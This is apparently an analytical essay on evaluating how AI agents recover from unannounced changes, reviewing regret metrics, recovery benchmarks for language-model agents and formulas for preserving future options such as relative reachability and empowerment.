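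An agent that ordered 72 hours ahead from the first week would have a static regret of zero without ever adapting. Its dynamic regret would be 1.0 because it turned down customers before the rule changed, so dynamic regret suits changing conditions better. Dynamic regret also includes agent A's steady shortfall, which the recovery measures leave out.

But dynamic regret is still a sum, so agents with equal mean performance over the same stream have equal regret. Plotting the running total shows how they differ. If each agent's performance stays at its week-ten level until week 15, B's total remains 2.0, while A's rises to 3.0 and C's to 4.0.

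V*(t) is hard to determine in practice. The tester can work it out in a simulator with two policies, but nobody knows the best possible week for a real firm. *Network resilience* describes a more modest alternative, in which the analyst draws a target curve and measures the area between it and the actual curve, so the result is only as good as the target.

### When the new conditions are harder

B's return to 1.0 shows that the old level was still achievable. In other cases the work itself gets harder, and a permanent drop may not reflect the agent's ability to adapt.

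Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two causes for image classifiers. They write A(t, τ) for the accuracy of a model trained on data from year t and tested on data from year τ, and divide it by the accuracy of a model trained on the test year itself:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ).

A value of 0.9 means that the old model keeps 90 per cent of the accuracy that retraining would give.

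One dataset used by Iovine and colleagues contains American school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, which the models had to classify as male or female. Around 1970, one model was about 99 per cent accurate on its own period and 77 per cent accurate on later years. Averaged over those later years, it kept about 90 per cent of the accuracy of retrained models, so the retrained models must have been about 86 per cent accurate (77 divided by 0.9). On these rounded figures, harder photographs account for 13 of the 22 lost points and the model's failure to adapt accounts for the other 9. Iovine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the harder data, which seems a little strong given this split.

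The ranking of models can also change. On satellite images, MoCo had the highest accuracy of six systems on its own period, at 32.8 per cent, but kept only 63.4 per cent of the retrained accuracy in later years. Synaptic Intelligence, which protects a network's important weights from change, started lower, at 30.8 per cent, but kept 80.1 per cent.

For the marquee firm, the counterpart of a retrained model is a fresh agent, but a fresh agent's score can be too low a reference. If a fresh agent reached only 0.6 under the 72-hour rule, C would count as fully recovered from its first affected week, even though B reached 1.0 in week ten and so much more was possible. Iovine and colleagues handle the same problem by capping g at 1 when an old model beats the retrained one. The tester also has to decide how much practice the fresh agent gets before the comparison.

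A high ratio can also hide a bad result. An agent that scores 0.45 where a fresh one scores 0.5 has a ratio of 0.9, but more than half of the firm's jobs still go wrong. It seems best to report the loss against both the old level and the fresh agent's score. The old level shows the owner what she has lost, and the fresh agent's score gives her an idea of how much of it another agent could recover.

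### Runs that never recover

C has no recovery time, so a tester who averages recovery times over many runs has to decide how to treat runs like C's. Leaving them out can make an agent that often fails to recover look better than one that always recovers. Suppose agent X returns in week two in two of ten runs and never returns in the other eight, while agent Y returns in week four in every run. Among the runs that recovered, X averages two weeks and Y averages four, so X looks twice as fast.

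Filling the gap with a placeholder causes a different error. Iovine and colleagues also measured how long it took for a model's accuracy to drift significantly from its starting level. They looked up to six years ahead and recorded a 7 if they found no significant drift. For one classifier of satellite images, the ten starting years gave one 2, one 6 and eight 7s, an average of 6.4 years. They conclude that significant drift appears after about six years, but the eight 7s show only that none was found within six years. With a ten-year window and a placeholder of 11, the same model could have averaged as much as 9.6 years.

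Such runs are censored, in the sense that survival analysis gives the word, and the same calculation applies with a return in place of a failure. Suppose a tester starts ten runs. Two return in week two. Two others crash in week three for technical reasons before returning, which leaves six, and three of those return in week four. The estimated share that has still not returned after week four is

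(1 − 2/10) × (1 − 3/6) = 0.4.

So the estimated share that has returned is 60 per cent. Counting the crashed runs as failures would give 50 per cent, and dropping them would give 62.5 per cent. The estimate assumes that the crashed runs were otherwise like the rest, which is not true if the tester stops runs because they look hopeless.

The share of runs that have returned by each week is usually more informative than a single average. The remaining loss should be reported too, because a run that ends at 0.94 and one that ends at 0.2 both count as not returned when the threshold is 0.95.

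### The size of the shift

A drop of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the shift was. Changing the notice period from 48 to 50 hours, for example, would barely test an agent. In *CHIRPs* (short for "change-induced regret proxies"), Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues (2024) tried to use the change itself to predict the damage. They studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

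The quantity that they wanted to predict is the loss from carrying on with the old policy:

scaled regret = (best − old) / (best − worst).

All three terms are expected rewards in the new environment. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest rewards any policy can get there, and "old" is the reward for the policy that was best before the change. If best is 1.0, old is 0.2 and worst is 0, the scaled regret is 0.8. Dividing by the range between best and worst adjusts for changes that alter how much reward any agent can get, such as a wall that blocks the way to a large reward.

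Calculating this directly means training new agents for every possible change, which takes a lot of computation, so Birkbeck and colleagues use a substitute. They take the same action in the same situation in both environments and measure how far apart the next outcomes are, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn one distribution of outcomes into the other.

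In a simple grid world, where an agent walks to a goal, the distance had a correlation of 0.875 with scaled regret across 10,500 variations. The correlation fell to 0.60 in the second test, which used 200 agents trained on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with growing errors in their sensors and motors. At that level, a straight line through the data would account for only about 36 per cent of the variance in regret.

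The distance has other limits as a measure. It is the same in both directions, but the harm often isn't. An agent used to ordering vans 48 hours ahead fails when the contractor demands 72, but an agent used to 72 hours loses little when the rule relaxes to 48. The same distance can also do more harm in one environment than in another. The robot agents lost all their performance at much smaller distances than the grid agents did. To correct for this, Birkbeck and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each environment that converts distance into expected regret.

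They also built an agent that groups similar tasks by this distance and learns one policy for each group. When the robot tasks switched at random, the agent succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time, against 64.9 per cent for the next best method. This is good evidence that tasks close together by this measure call for similar behaviour. It is weaker support for using the distance to compare recoveries, because scaled regret measures the loss before any learning. A CHIRP could help scale the depth of a drop, but it does not predict how long recovery should take.

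For language-model agents, a simpler baseline would be a copy of the agent with its notes frozen at the moment of the shift. The share of the loss that the learning agent avoids would then be 1 − L / L(frozen). If the frozen copy scored 0.2 in each of the five affected weeks, it would lose an area of 4.0, and B and C would each have avoided half of that loss. This metric is only a proposal and, like the area, it can't distinguish B from C.

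### DARPA's Performance Recovery metric

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on lifelong learning machines in 2018. Its teams built systems that learned series of tasks in simulators for household robots, drones, cars, open-world exploration and the video game StarCraft II. The evaluators designed a metric called Performance Recovery to measure whether a system recovers faster as it gains experience. The PyPI download page for the programme's software, *Lifelong Learning Metrics (L2Metrics)*, lists it as one of six metrics. Baker, New and colleagues (2023) keep the other five in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* and explain why Performance Recovery was unsuccessful.

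The calculation starts with a task that the system has already learned. Its performance at the end of that block of training becomes the reference level. The evaluators then change the task, for example by adding heavy traffic to a driving simulation, and count how many learning experiences (here, complete drives) the system needs to get back to the reference. They repeat this with further changes, which gives a series of recovery times r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Finally, they fit a straight line to the series and reverse the sign of its slope, so that a higher value is better:

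PR = −(slope of rᵢ against i).

A system that recovers after 50, 40, 30 and 20 drives has a PR of 10. The final score is the mean over all tasks.

PR measures how much a system's recovery improves, not how quickly it recovers. A system that needs 20 drives after every change scores 0, while one that needs 500, 490, 480 and 470 drives after successive changes scores 10. The score fits the question the evaluators asked, but it is misleading unless reported alongside the recovery times.

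Baker and colleagues had assumed that a system would "bounce back" when a task returned, but some systems never regained their earlier performance. They connect this failure to other research in which a system's earliest experiences had a lasting effect on its final performance. When a system didn't recover, the metric used the length of the training block plus one as a placeholder for its recovery time. In blocks of 100 drives, a system that never recovers therefore gets 101 each time and a PR of 0, the same as the system that always recovers in 20 drives. If the blocks shrank from 100 drives to 80 and then 60, its recovery times would be 101, 81 and 61, and its PR would be 20 even though it still never recovered.

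Scores also varied so much from one experience to the next that the evaluators found it hard to decide which earlier level to use as the reference, or to tell whether a system had returned to it. If a block ended on a lucky run, the system would have to match a level it had never reliably held.

The noise then compounded, because a recovery time depends on when a noisy curve crosses a line, and PR is the slope of several such times. If each recovery time has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 drives, the slope over four changes has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5. A system that truly recovers four drives faster with each change would be hard to distinguish from one that isn't improving. More changes would help, but the metric already required scenarios that repeat tasks many times. Baker and colleagues considered a statistical test designed for highly variable results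 and found that it needed too much computing.

They hope to reformulate the metric. In the meantime, they advise evaluators to keep formulas simple and to be especially wary of metrics built on other metrics. They also advise setting a plain performance threshold in each environment to check that a system has learned anything, and comparing the system with a single-task expert, a system trained on only one task. Their most robust metric, Relative Performance, makes this comparison by dividing the system's total score on a task by the expert's total.

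But a ratio of totals has the same weakness as the area. Against an expert that scores 1.0 in every week after the shift, B and C both have a Relative Performance of 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.6. Remaining loss is just as simple to compute and separates them, with 0 for B and 0.4 for C. A tester could make it less noisy by averaging the last few weeks of the window, provided the window is long enough for an agent like B to have settled by then.

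## Recovery tests for language-model agents

A performance curve can show that an agent's scores fell and then rose again, but not how the agent recovered. The marquee firm's agent might have corrected its note about the delivery contractor, or it might be paying a rush fee on every job. A language-model agent keeps much of what it learns as text, so a tester can find out which by reading its notes after each task and grading them alongside the results.

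### Running a shift test

The tester builds a stream of tasks that depend on the same facts, so a fact learned early helps with later tasks. Partway through, the tester changes some of those facts without telling the agent and leaves the rest alone. To measure how much the agent's notes help, the tester runs the same model again, wiping its notes after every task.

Huang and colleagues built ReScopeBench, which has 352 tasks and 26 silent changes across 18 simulated environments. They listed facts that an agent could discover with its tools, wrote tasks that needed those facts, and then chose changes that would make some of the facts false. The facts cover structure (where things are and how they connect) and rules. In the cinema environment, for example, the first change cancels some showings and opens replacements, and the second alters which checkout channels certain pricing policies accept.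 Before testing any model, they replayed a reference solution to each stream and checked that the tools revealed each change and that the budget left room to correct for it.

The changes must be unannounced because an agent that is told of a change doesn't have to detect it. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports on a memory that discards saved answers when it is notified of a change. It gave 125 outdated answers per 10,000 queries when notified of 80 per cent of changes, and 810 when notified of none. Adding a detector that looks for signs of unannounced changes reduced the number from 810 to 66.

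The run without notes helps show whether an agent did badly because its knowledge was outdated or because the task was hard. If the ninth task is hard, both runs should do badly on it. If only the run with notes gets worse, the notes are the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect in ReScopeBench because no model scored above 25.86 out of 100 without its notes, so those scores could not fall much when a task got harder. The environments of the two runs also become more different over time, because each run leaves behind its own bookings and files.

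A better control would be a copy of the stream without the shift. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) used such copies for 20 synthetic people, each with a year of emails, calendar entries and other records. At the end of the ninth month, each person's history split into branches that were identical except for the shift. In one branch, the person redefined terms such as "important contacts". Over the next eight weeks, stored values needed to change in 558 cases, but 336 of those changes would have been needed anyway as new meetings and messages arrived. Without the unshifted copy, a tester would have attributed all 558 to the redefinition.

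### Four stages of a repair

In ReScopeBench's filesystem environment, GPT-5.5 recovered from a changed folder by correcting its own notes. It had noted which folder should receive an index called Riverlight Ledger, and the testers replaced that folder before the seventh task. The agent's next attempt failed with an error about the delivery policy, and the agent saved a warning that its stored details were out of date. In the ninth task it looked up both the policy and the folder, found that only the folder had changed, and corrected that detail while keeping the other five. It then used the corrected note in five later tasks without looking the details up again.

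The agent had to notice that something had changed, find the new fact, revise its notes, and act on them, and it could have failed at any of these stages. The marquee firm's agent might treat each of the contractor's refusals as bad luck and never suspect a new rule. It might suspect one but not look up the contractor's terms. It might read the new terms but not save them, or save "72 hours" and still order the next van two days ahead. The contractor refuses the delivery in all four cases, so the job gets the same score.

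### Grading the notes

Huang and colleagues use two measures of how an agent's notes change after a shift. A language model grades the notes against a private list of correct facts. Update coverage is the share of new facts that the notes contain after the first affected task:

UC = 100 × (new facts correctly recorded) / (all new facts).

Recovery timeliness depends on when the notes are first completely right:

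RT = 100 × (L − τ + 1) / L.

L is the number of tasks from the first affected one until the next change or the end of the stream. τ is the first of those tasks after which the notes correctly contain all the new facts and every related fact the agent knew before the change that still holds. If that never happens, RT is 0.

Suppose the marquee firm's contractor raises its notice period to 72 hours and replaces email bookings with a web form. The depot's gate code stays the same. Two agents, F and G, both knew the code. The next change comes after five jobs.

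| After job | Correct facts in F's notes | Correct facts in G's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice, gate code | Gate code |
| 2 | Notice, form | Notice, form, gate code |
| 3 | Notice, form | Notice, form, gate code |
| 4 | Notice, form, gate code | Notice, form, gate code |
| 5 | Notice, form, gate code | Notice, gate code |

F has one of the two new facts after the first job, so its UC is 50. It then loses the gate code while rewriting the entry, and its notes aren't complete until the fourth job, which gives an RT of 100 × (5 − 4 + 1) / 5 = 40. G has a UC of 0 and an RT of 80. Losing the booking form in the fifth job doesn't lower G's RT, because RT depends only on when the notes are first fully corrected.

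An agent can also get a higher RT score because it knew less before the change. If F had never known the gate code, it would have needed only the two new facts, and its RT would have been 80 instead of 40. An RT score is therefore best read alongside a measure of the agent's prior knowledge.

The score also depends on the length of the window, L. In the backup environment, the change comes before the fifth of 16 tasks, so L is 12, and an agent that completes its correction on the third affected task scores 83. In the supply-chain finance environment, the change comes before the thirteenth task, so L is 4, and completing the correction on the third affected task scores 50. Models can still be compared with each other because they all face the same windows, but it is hard to compare recovery speed between environments.

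### How 20 models responded

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest scores for both update coverage (37.63) and timeliness (78.72). GPT-6 Astra came second on timeliness, with 74.12, but tenth on update coverage, with 29.37. An agent that finished every correction on the third task of an eight-task window would score 75 on timeliness, so the strongest models usually caught up fairly soon.

Astra ranked tenth on update coverage, but only about four points separate second place from tenth, and each model went through each environment only once with its notes. The scores support the conclusion that all the models left most corrections until later tasks more strongly than the conclusion that Astra is slower than the other models.

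Low update coverage could mean that the agents had never learned the old facts. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues selected 487 cases in which an agent had recorded all the facts that were about to change and at least one related fact that would stay valid.

| After affected task | New facts correctly recorded | Still-valid facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.47% | 89.05% |
| 2 | 43.07% | 88.07% |
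| 3 | 59.40% | 90.38% |
| 4 | 64.63% | 91.07% |

The agents kept most of the facts that were still true, so the typical failure wasn't deleting a whole entry. But after four tasks, over a third of the new facts were still missing or wrong.

An agent can't save a fact it hasn't seen, so some of that delay is unrelated to how well agents maintain their notes. In the filesystem environment, Huang and colleagues checked whether each agent had looked up the new folder before grading its notes. They followed 122 changed facts, counting each fact once for each agent that had known the old version.

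| After affected task | Correctly recorded | Looked up, but missing or wrong in the notes | No lookup found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 | 101 |
| 2 | 59 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 91 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 92 | 26 | 4 |

After the first affected task, agents' main problem was finding the new facts. By the fourth, they had looked up nearly all of them, and the remaining failures were in their notes. Of the 26 facts missing or wrong then, agents had never recorded 12 correctly and had recorded the other 14 but later lost them. Qwen3.8-Max, for instance, saved some new folder identifiers after the second affected task but had dropped them two tasks later. Qwen3.5-35B wrote the new identifiers in one file and left the old ones in another. Update coverage is still a fair way to compare models that face the same tasks, but a score of 30 doesn't mean an agent ignored 70 per cent of what it saw.

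Losing a correction was also fairly common elsewhere. Huang and colleagues followed 1,520 completed corrections for two further tasks, and 10.26 per cent became incomplete again. These losses don't lower the timeliness score. Alongside RT, a tester could report the share of corrections that remain complete after two or three more tasks. This would require no extra grading, since the graders already check the notes after every task.

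Grading the notes also helps to explain dips in the task scores. In the 24-task streams, performance fell at the ninth task and again at the seventeenth. At the first dip, the agents' recorded knowledge of structure fell by 18.92 points, while their knowledge of rules barely changed. At the second, their knowledge of rules fell by 15.97 points, while their knowledge of structure stayed about the same. The task scores alone would not have shown that different knowledge had gone out of date each time.

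Changes that caused similar losses at first could leave very different losses later. Huang and colleagues measured the advantage of notes as the score with notes minus the score without them. Structural changes cut this advantage by 35.98 points at the first affected task, and changes to the tools needed for an operation cut it by 36.63. By the fourth affected task, agents in the structural group were only 0.16 points below their earlier advantage, while those in the tool group were still 8.69 points below it. One plausible reason is that replacing an identifier is easier than relearning a procedure. In the course registration environment, for example, the agent could no longer enroll some students in the usual way and had to put them in a queue and then promote them. But the tool group contains only two changes, in two environments, so the difference could also come from those particular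 applications.

Comparing earlier changes with later ones is also risky. In streams with two changes, the average score over the first four affected tasks was 55.94 after the first change and 62.15 after the second. The later tasks had different requirements and the later changes altered different facts, so the higher score may not mean that the agent got better at recovering. Huang and colleagues decline to call it faster recovery. One way to test whether recovery improved would be to run half the streams with the changes in the opposite order.

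### Finding the stage that failed

MemShift offers a way to calculate how much noticing a change is worth. Let m be the share of changed values that a memory fails to mark as out of date, r the share of marked values that it then corrects successfully, and a the share of unmarked values that are right anyway. The overall accuracy on changed values is

Update = (1 − m)r + ma.

Values can be right without being marked because the memory sometimes adds a new entry when fresh records arrive.

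A user might define "important contacts" as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks, then change that definition. In one test, a memory system that never marked anything as out of date gave the right value after such changes 7.5 per cent of the time. A second system marked nearly every change and had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, work out the value again, but was right 6.7 per cent of the time. The scores are almost the same even though the second system detected most changes, because the model usually recalculated the value incorrectly.

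Noticing changes better would not have helped that second memory, because its method of revision was unreliable. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues made revision reliable by replacing the model's calculation with exact code, the memory that marked changes got 100 per cent right, against 61.8 per cent for one that did not.

The same study separates failures to find evidence from failures to revise values. Claude Sonnet 5.5's main problem was missing evidence. It corrected 50.0 per cent of the changed definition-based values when it saw a limited selection of the records, and 91.8 per cent when it saw all the relevant ones. Qwen3.5-9B usually failed at the calculation even with all the relevant records, correcting only 7.1 per cent of the values.

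A low value of m can be misleading, because a memory can bring m close to zero by treating everything as out of date. The main memory in MemShift came close to doing this. After a redefinition, it marked 99.3 per cent of the unchanged values as out of date, so it was in effect recalculating everything at every check. A more selective version watched only the records that the model had cited for each value. It detected every redefinition but missed many later changes, mostly because a new record that the model had not yet cited became relevant. Testers should therefore report false alarms as well as missed changes, especially when each recalculation costs money.

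An agent may make a wrong decision even when its memory contains the correct fact. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memories whose searches returned the same top result for every query. When the results carried no dates, the accuracy of the answers based on them still differed by 29.5 and 65.6 points in the reported comparisons. A search can rank the current value first but also return an older one, and the model then has to choose between them.

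*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests the final stage with 400 scenarios in which later information makes an earlier memory invalid without directly contradicting it. It uses three kinds of question. One checks whether the model recognises that the old belief is out of date, another assumes that the belief is still true, and the third asks for advice that should reflect the change. A customer of the marquee firm, for example, might mention moving from a farmhouse to a flat, and later ask which marquee would suit the lawn. The paper reports that models often accept the outdated assumption in such a question.

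Agents are much more likely to succeed when they know the right facts. In two ReScopeBench environments, Huang and colleagues compared requests within the same tasks. Agents fulfilled 95.31 per cent of requests when their notes already contained everything needed, and 71.28 per cent when something was missing. The requests may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the notes.

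An agent can also fail by checking too often whether its notes are outdated. One task in a clinical records environment asked for four corrections within a budget of 17 units. Each correction used two units, and each check of a record used five. All the agents had correct notes, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 made the four corrections without checking any records, using eight units. GPT-5.4 checked three records first, which used 15 units and left enough for only one correction. It had some reason for caution, because its notes included a warning that one of the four records had earlier been rejected. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had a similar warning in its notes, checked only that record, and completed all four corrections using 13 units. A good test of recovery therefore needs checking to use up a limited budget, because otherwise the safest strategy is to check every note.

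*Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* locates the weak stage differently. It gives an agent a stream of programming tasks, then switches to mathematics. It turns adaptation on or off separately for retrieving, writing and managing memories, so a faster recovery can be attributed to one of the three. This is easier than inspecting all the notes, but it identifies only which part of the memory system matters, not which facts the system got wrong.

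### Chains of versions

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns one task into a series of versions, whereas ReScopeBench changes the world during a stream. The part that uses a computer terminal expands 89 tasks into 441 versions, with four or five in each chain. In one chain, the agent must always publish a web page on the same port, but the deployment method, file location, permissions and branch rules change from version to version. Each version comes with its own instructions, so an agent may learn of a change by reading them, unlike in ReScopeBench.

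Xu and colleagues report step accuracy, the share of versions solved, and chain accuracy, which in the terminal tasks is the share of chains in which the agent solves every version. Averaged over eight models, step accuracy was 43.6 per cent and chain accuracy was 21.5 per cent. The ranking of models also differed between the two scores. GPT-5.5 had higher step accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.8 against 53.8 per cent) but lower chain accuracy (31.8 against 39.3 per cent).

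The chain scores would be lower even if the environment never changed, so they don't really support the testers' view that agents struggle to stay reliable as it evolves. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 62.8 per cent chance of solving each of five versions, it would complete only about 10 per cent of chains. Its actual score of 31.8 per cent is higher because some tasks are easy in every version and others are hard in every version. To isolate the effect of change, the testers would also need to run each agent five times on the unchanged task and compare the two chain scores.

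Chain accuracy is also a poor measure of recovery. In the software part of EvoArena, which has 50 chains of code changes from 12 repositories, it is the number of steps solved before the first failure, divided by the length of the chain. An agent that fails the first of ten steps and solves the other nine therefore scores 0, while one that solves the first three and fails the rest scores 0.3.

Each step in the software chains has tests for the new behaviour and separate tests for existing behaviour that should still work. The second group is a useful test of retention because it detects when an agent breaks an old feature while adding a new one. Xu and colleagues also tried a memory that records the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence for each of its revisions. With this memory, the share of steps that broke existing behaviour fell from 9.09 to 6.32 per cent, averaged over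 three models.

Such a history would also help if a change were later reversed. Suppose the marquee firm's contractor returns to 48 hours' notice in October. An agent that had overwritten its note would have to rediscover the old rule, while one that had kept the history might recognise it after the first accepted booking. None of the 26 changes in ReScopeBench is described as a return to an earlier state, so its scores don't reward keeping the old fact and noting when it applied.

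After each software step, the testers replace the agent's code with the reference solution. This keeps one bad edit from ruining the nine steps that follow, and every agent starts each step with the same code, but the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

### Recovering from mistakes

Recovery-Bench starts agents in the middle of a failed attempt (Letta, *Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025). The testers gave terminal tasks to a weak model, GPT-4o mini, and kept the attempts that failed. They then asked stronger models to finish the tasks from the files and settings left behind. Some of the new agents saw only this damaged environment, while others also received either a summary of the first model's actions or the full list.

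The average success rate was 26.3 per cent in the original setting and 11.2 per cent in the recovery setting. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, while GPT-5, which had solved only 20.2 per cent of tasks from a clean start, came first. These models date from mid-2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. Letta sells software for managing agents' memory, which gives it an interest in showing that leftover context is a problem.

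The 15-point drop probably overstates the harm done by the damaged environment. The testers kept only failed attempts, so the tasks were harder than average, and a fair comparison would run the same tasks from a clean start. The comparison between the three recovery settings avoids this problem. Agents did best with the damaged environment alone, worse with a summary, and worst with the full history. More information about the failure, at least in the form they received, made the models less likely to fix it.

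Recovering from a mistake and recovering from an outside change require different repairs. Suppose the contractor fails to deliver a marquee on Saturday. If the contractor has changed its notice period, the agent's note was once correct and now needs the new period, but the rest of what the agent knows about the contractor is probably still right. If the agent booked the wrong Saturday, the note is still correct, and the agent has to cancel the van it booked, book another for the right date and perhaps apologise to the customer. An agent that confuses the two cases will either rewrite a correct note or leave the van booked for the wrong date.

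The agent's own records are mostly reliable after an outside change and show what used to work. After a mistake, however, they include the reasoning that led to it, and the results from Recovery-Bench suggest that this can lead a model to continue with the same approach. Those results come from models recovering from another model's mistakes. An agent may treat its own earlier reasoning differently, so a fuller test would also restart each model from its own failures.

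Other tests cover different kinds of disruption. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates recovery from external failures. *AgentChangeBench* has the user change the goal partway through a conversation and measures how long the agent takes to adapt. GPT-4o recovered in 92.2 per cent of the airline-booking cases, and a Gemini model in 48.6 per cent. *ContinuityBench* interrupts an agent at a chosen point, restarts it on the half-finished task, and compares the result with an uninterrupted run. A high score on one of these tests is weak evidence about performance on the others, because an agent may have to detect some disruptions itself. For example, a user usually says when her goal has changed, but a contractor may change his terms without telling the agent.

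### Whether recovery changes the choice of agent

A separate recovery test is only worth running if it would lead someone to choose a different agent. In *ShiftBench*, Zhang (2026) examined whether it would for memory policies, the methods that determine what an agent stores and retrieves. Zhang divided two existing memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Long, into segments with shifts between them, then scored each policy on ordinary long-run accuracy and on recovery after the shift, called Recovery@T.

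The two scores often ranked the policies differently. For simple keyword-search methods on LoCoMo, the rank correlation after an interruption was −0.30, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite. The inversion rate was 0.60, meaning the two scores ordered six of every ten pairs of policies differently. On HaluMem-Long, the correlation was 0.02 and the inversion rate 0.50. These are the values one would expect from two unrelated rankings, so a policy's average accuracy there did not predict how well it recovered, though Zhang calls the result a smaller reversal.

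There is less evidence for an actual reversal. A correlation of −0.30 is weak, and it comes from keyword search, which is much simpler than the memory systems in many current agents. In ReScopeBench, the models with the best task scores also tended to recover well. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on update coverage, timeliness and task score with notes, and GPT-6 Astra came second on timeliness and task score. Average performance may therefore be a reasonable first filter when models differ greatly in ability, but a poor way to choose between memory methods that run on the same model.

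## Defining and counting preserved options

A recovery score measures how well an agent does its own work after a change, but not what that work leaves other people able to do. Economists explained why open choices have value long before AI researchers wrote formulas to count them, and those explanations help in judging the formulas.

### Why an open choice has value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when development is irreversible and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. They showed that if those benefits will become clearer with time, preservation has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, because someone who waits can use what they learn to decide whether to build. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision when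 outcomes are uncertain.

The marquee firm's storage contract has the same structure. Suppose that signing for twelve months in May would save the owner £1,200. If she keeps paying by the month instead, she will find out in June whether the yard across the river has space. There is a 30 per cent chance that it does, and moving there would save her £3,000. If it doesn't, she can still sign the original contract in June and save £1,100. Waiting is worth, on average,

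0.3 × 3,000 + 0.7 × 1,100 = £1,670.

If she had to fix her June choice in advance, she would do best to plan to sign then for £1,100, because counting on the new yard would bring only £900 on average. The chance to learn is therefore worth 1,670 − 1,100 = £570. An agent that ignored it would compare £1,200 with £1,100 and sign in May, leaving the owner £470 worse off on average than if it had waited. The calculation uses plain averages, so it holds even if she doesn't dislike risk, provided she learns something by waiting. If she could find out about the new yard only by storing a few tables there, the same reasoning would favour a small trial over doing nothing.

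A person may also be unsure what she will want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), Kreps studied choices among sets of options from which a person will later pick one. He considered people who rate a set at least as highly as any smaller set contained in it, and who may rate two options together above either one alone. He proved that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a set A can then take the form

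V(A) = Σ p(t) × max u(x, t),

where t is a possible future taste, p(t) is its probability, u(x, t) is the value of option x to someone with that taste, and the maximum covers the options in A.

Suppose the owner will be either short of money or tired by June, with equal probability. Working Sundays is worth 10 to her if she is short of money and 2 if she is tired, while resting is worth 4 and 8 respectively. Committing to either now is worth 6 on average, and keeping both open is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. Adding a third option that is never her best would leave the value at 9, so counting options can overstate how much freedom she has.

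More options can make a person worse off. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer commitment. The owner might want her Sundays blocked so that customers can't talk her into working. An agent that reopened them would increase the number of options but defeat her purpose.

### Four formulas

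AI researchers came to the same subject by studying side effects. An agent told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, and no designer can list everything it should leave alone. The researchers therefore tried to measure what remains possible after the agent has acted.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with how easily an agent in state x can reach state y:

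R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ].

N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum covers every policy the agent could follow. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state three steps away has 0.729, and an unreachable state has 0. Relative reachability is the average fall in these values compared with a baseline state b:

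RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where s is the current state, S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum covers every y in S. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a gain in one place from cancelling a loss in another. Some earlier methods considered only whether the agent could return to one reference state, and they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Because the exact formula compares every pair of states, it is practical only in tiny simulated worlds, and tests of working agents need estimates.

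Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how well the agent could pursue a set of stand-in goals, which they call auxiliary reward functions. Their method is attainable utility preservation:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward available under goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step, R(s, a) is the reward for the real task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Five goals, even randomly generated ones, were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue others. But the grid was very small,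 so one stuck crate affects a large share of what an agent can do.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat the current task as the first of two. The agent earns extra reward for how well it could complete an unknown second task from the state it leaves behind:

r(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete task i from state s. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and the paper sets it equal for all tasks. β is the importance of later tasks, and D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. The sum has the same form as Kreps's, with future tasks in place of future tastes.

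A second version adds a baseline state b and replaces Vᵢ(s) with E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]. The agent then gets no reward for preserving its ability to do a task that would have become impossible anyway. In a deterministic environment, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the oldest of the four measures, empowerment, in 2005:

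empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′).

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information, I, between an agent's action, A, and the resulting state, S′. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that the action gives about the result, and the maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, so a free choice among eight outcomes gives 3 bits.

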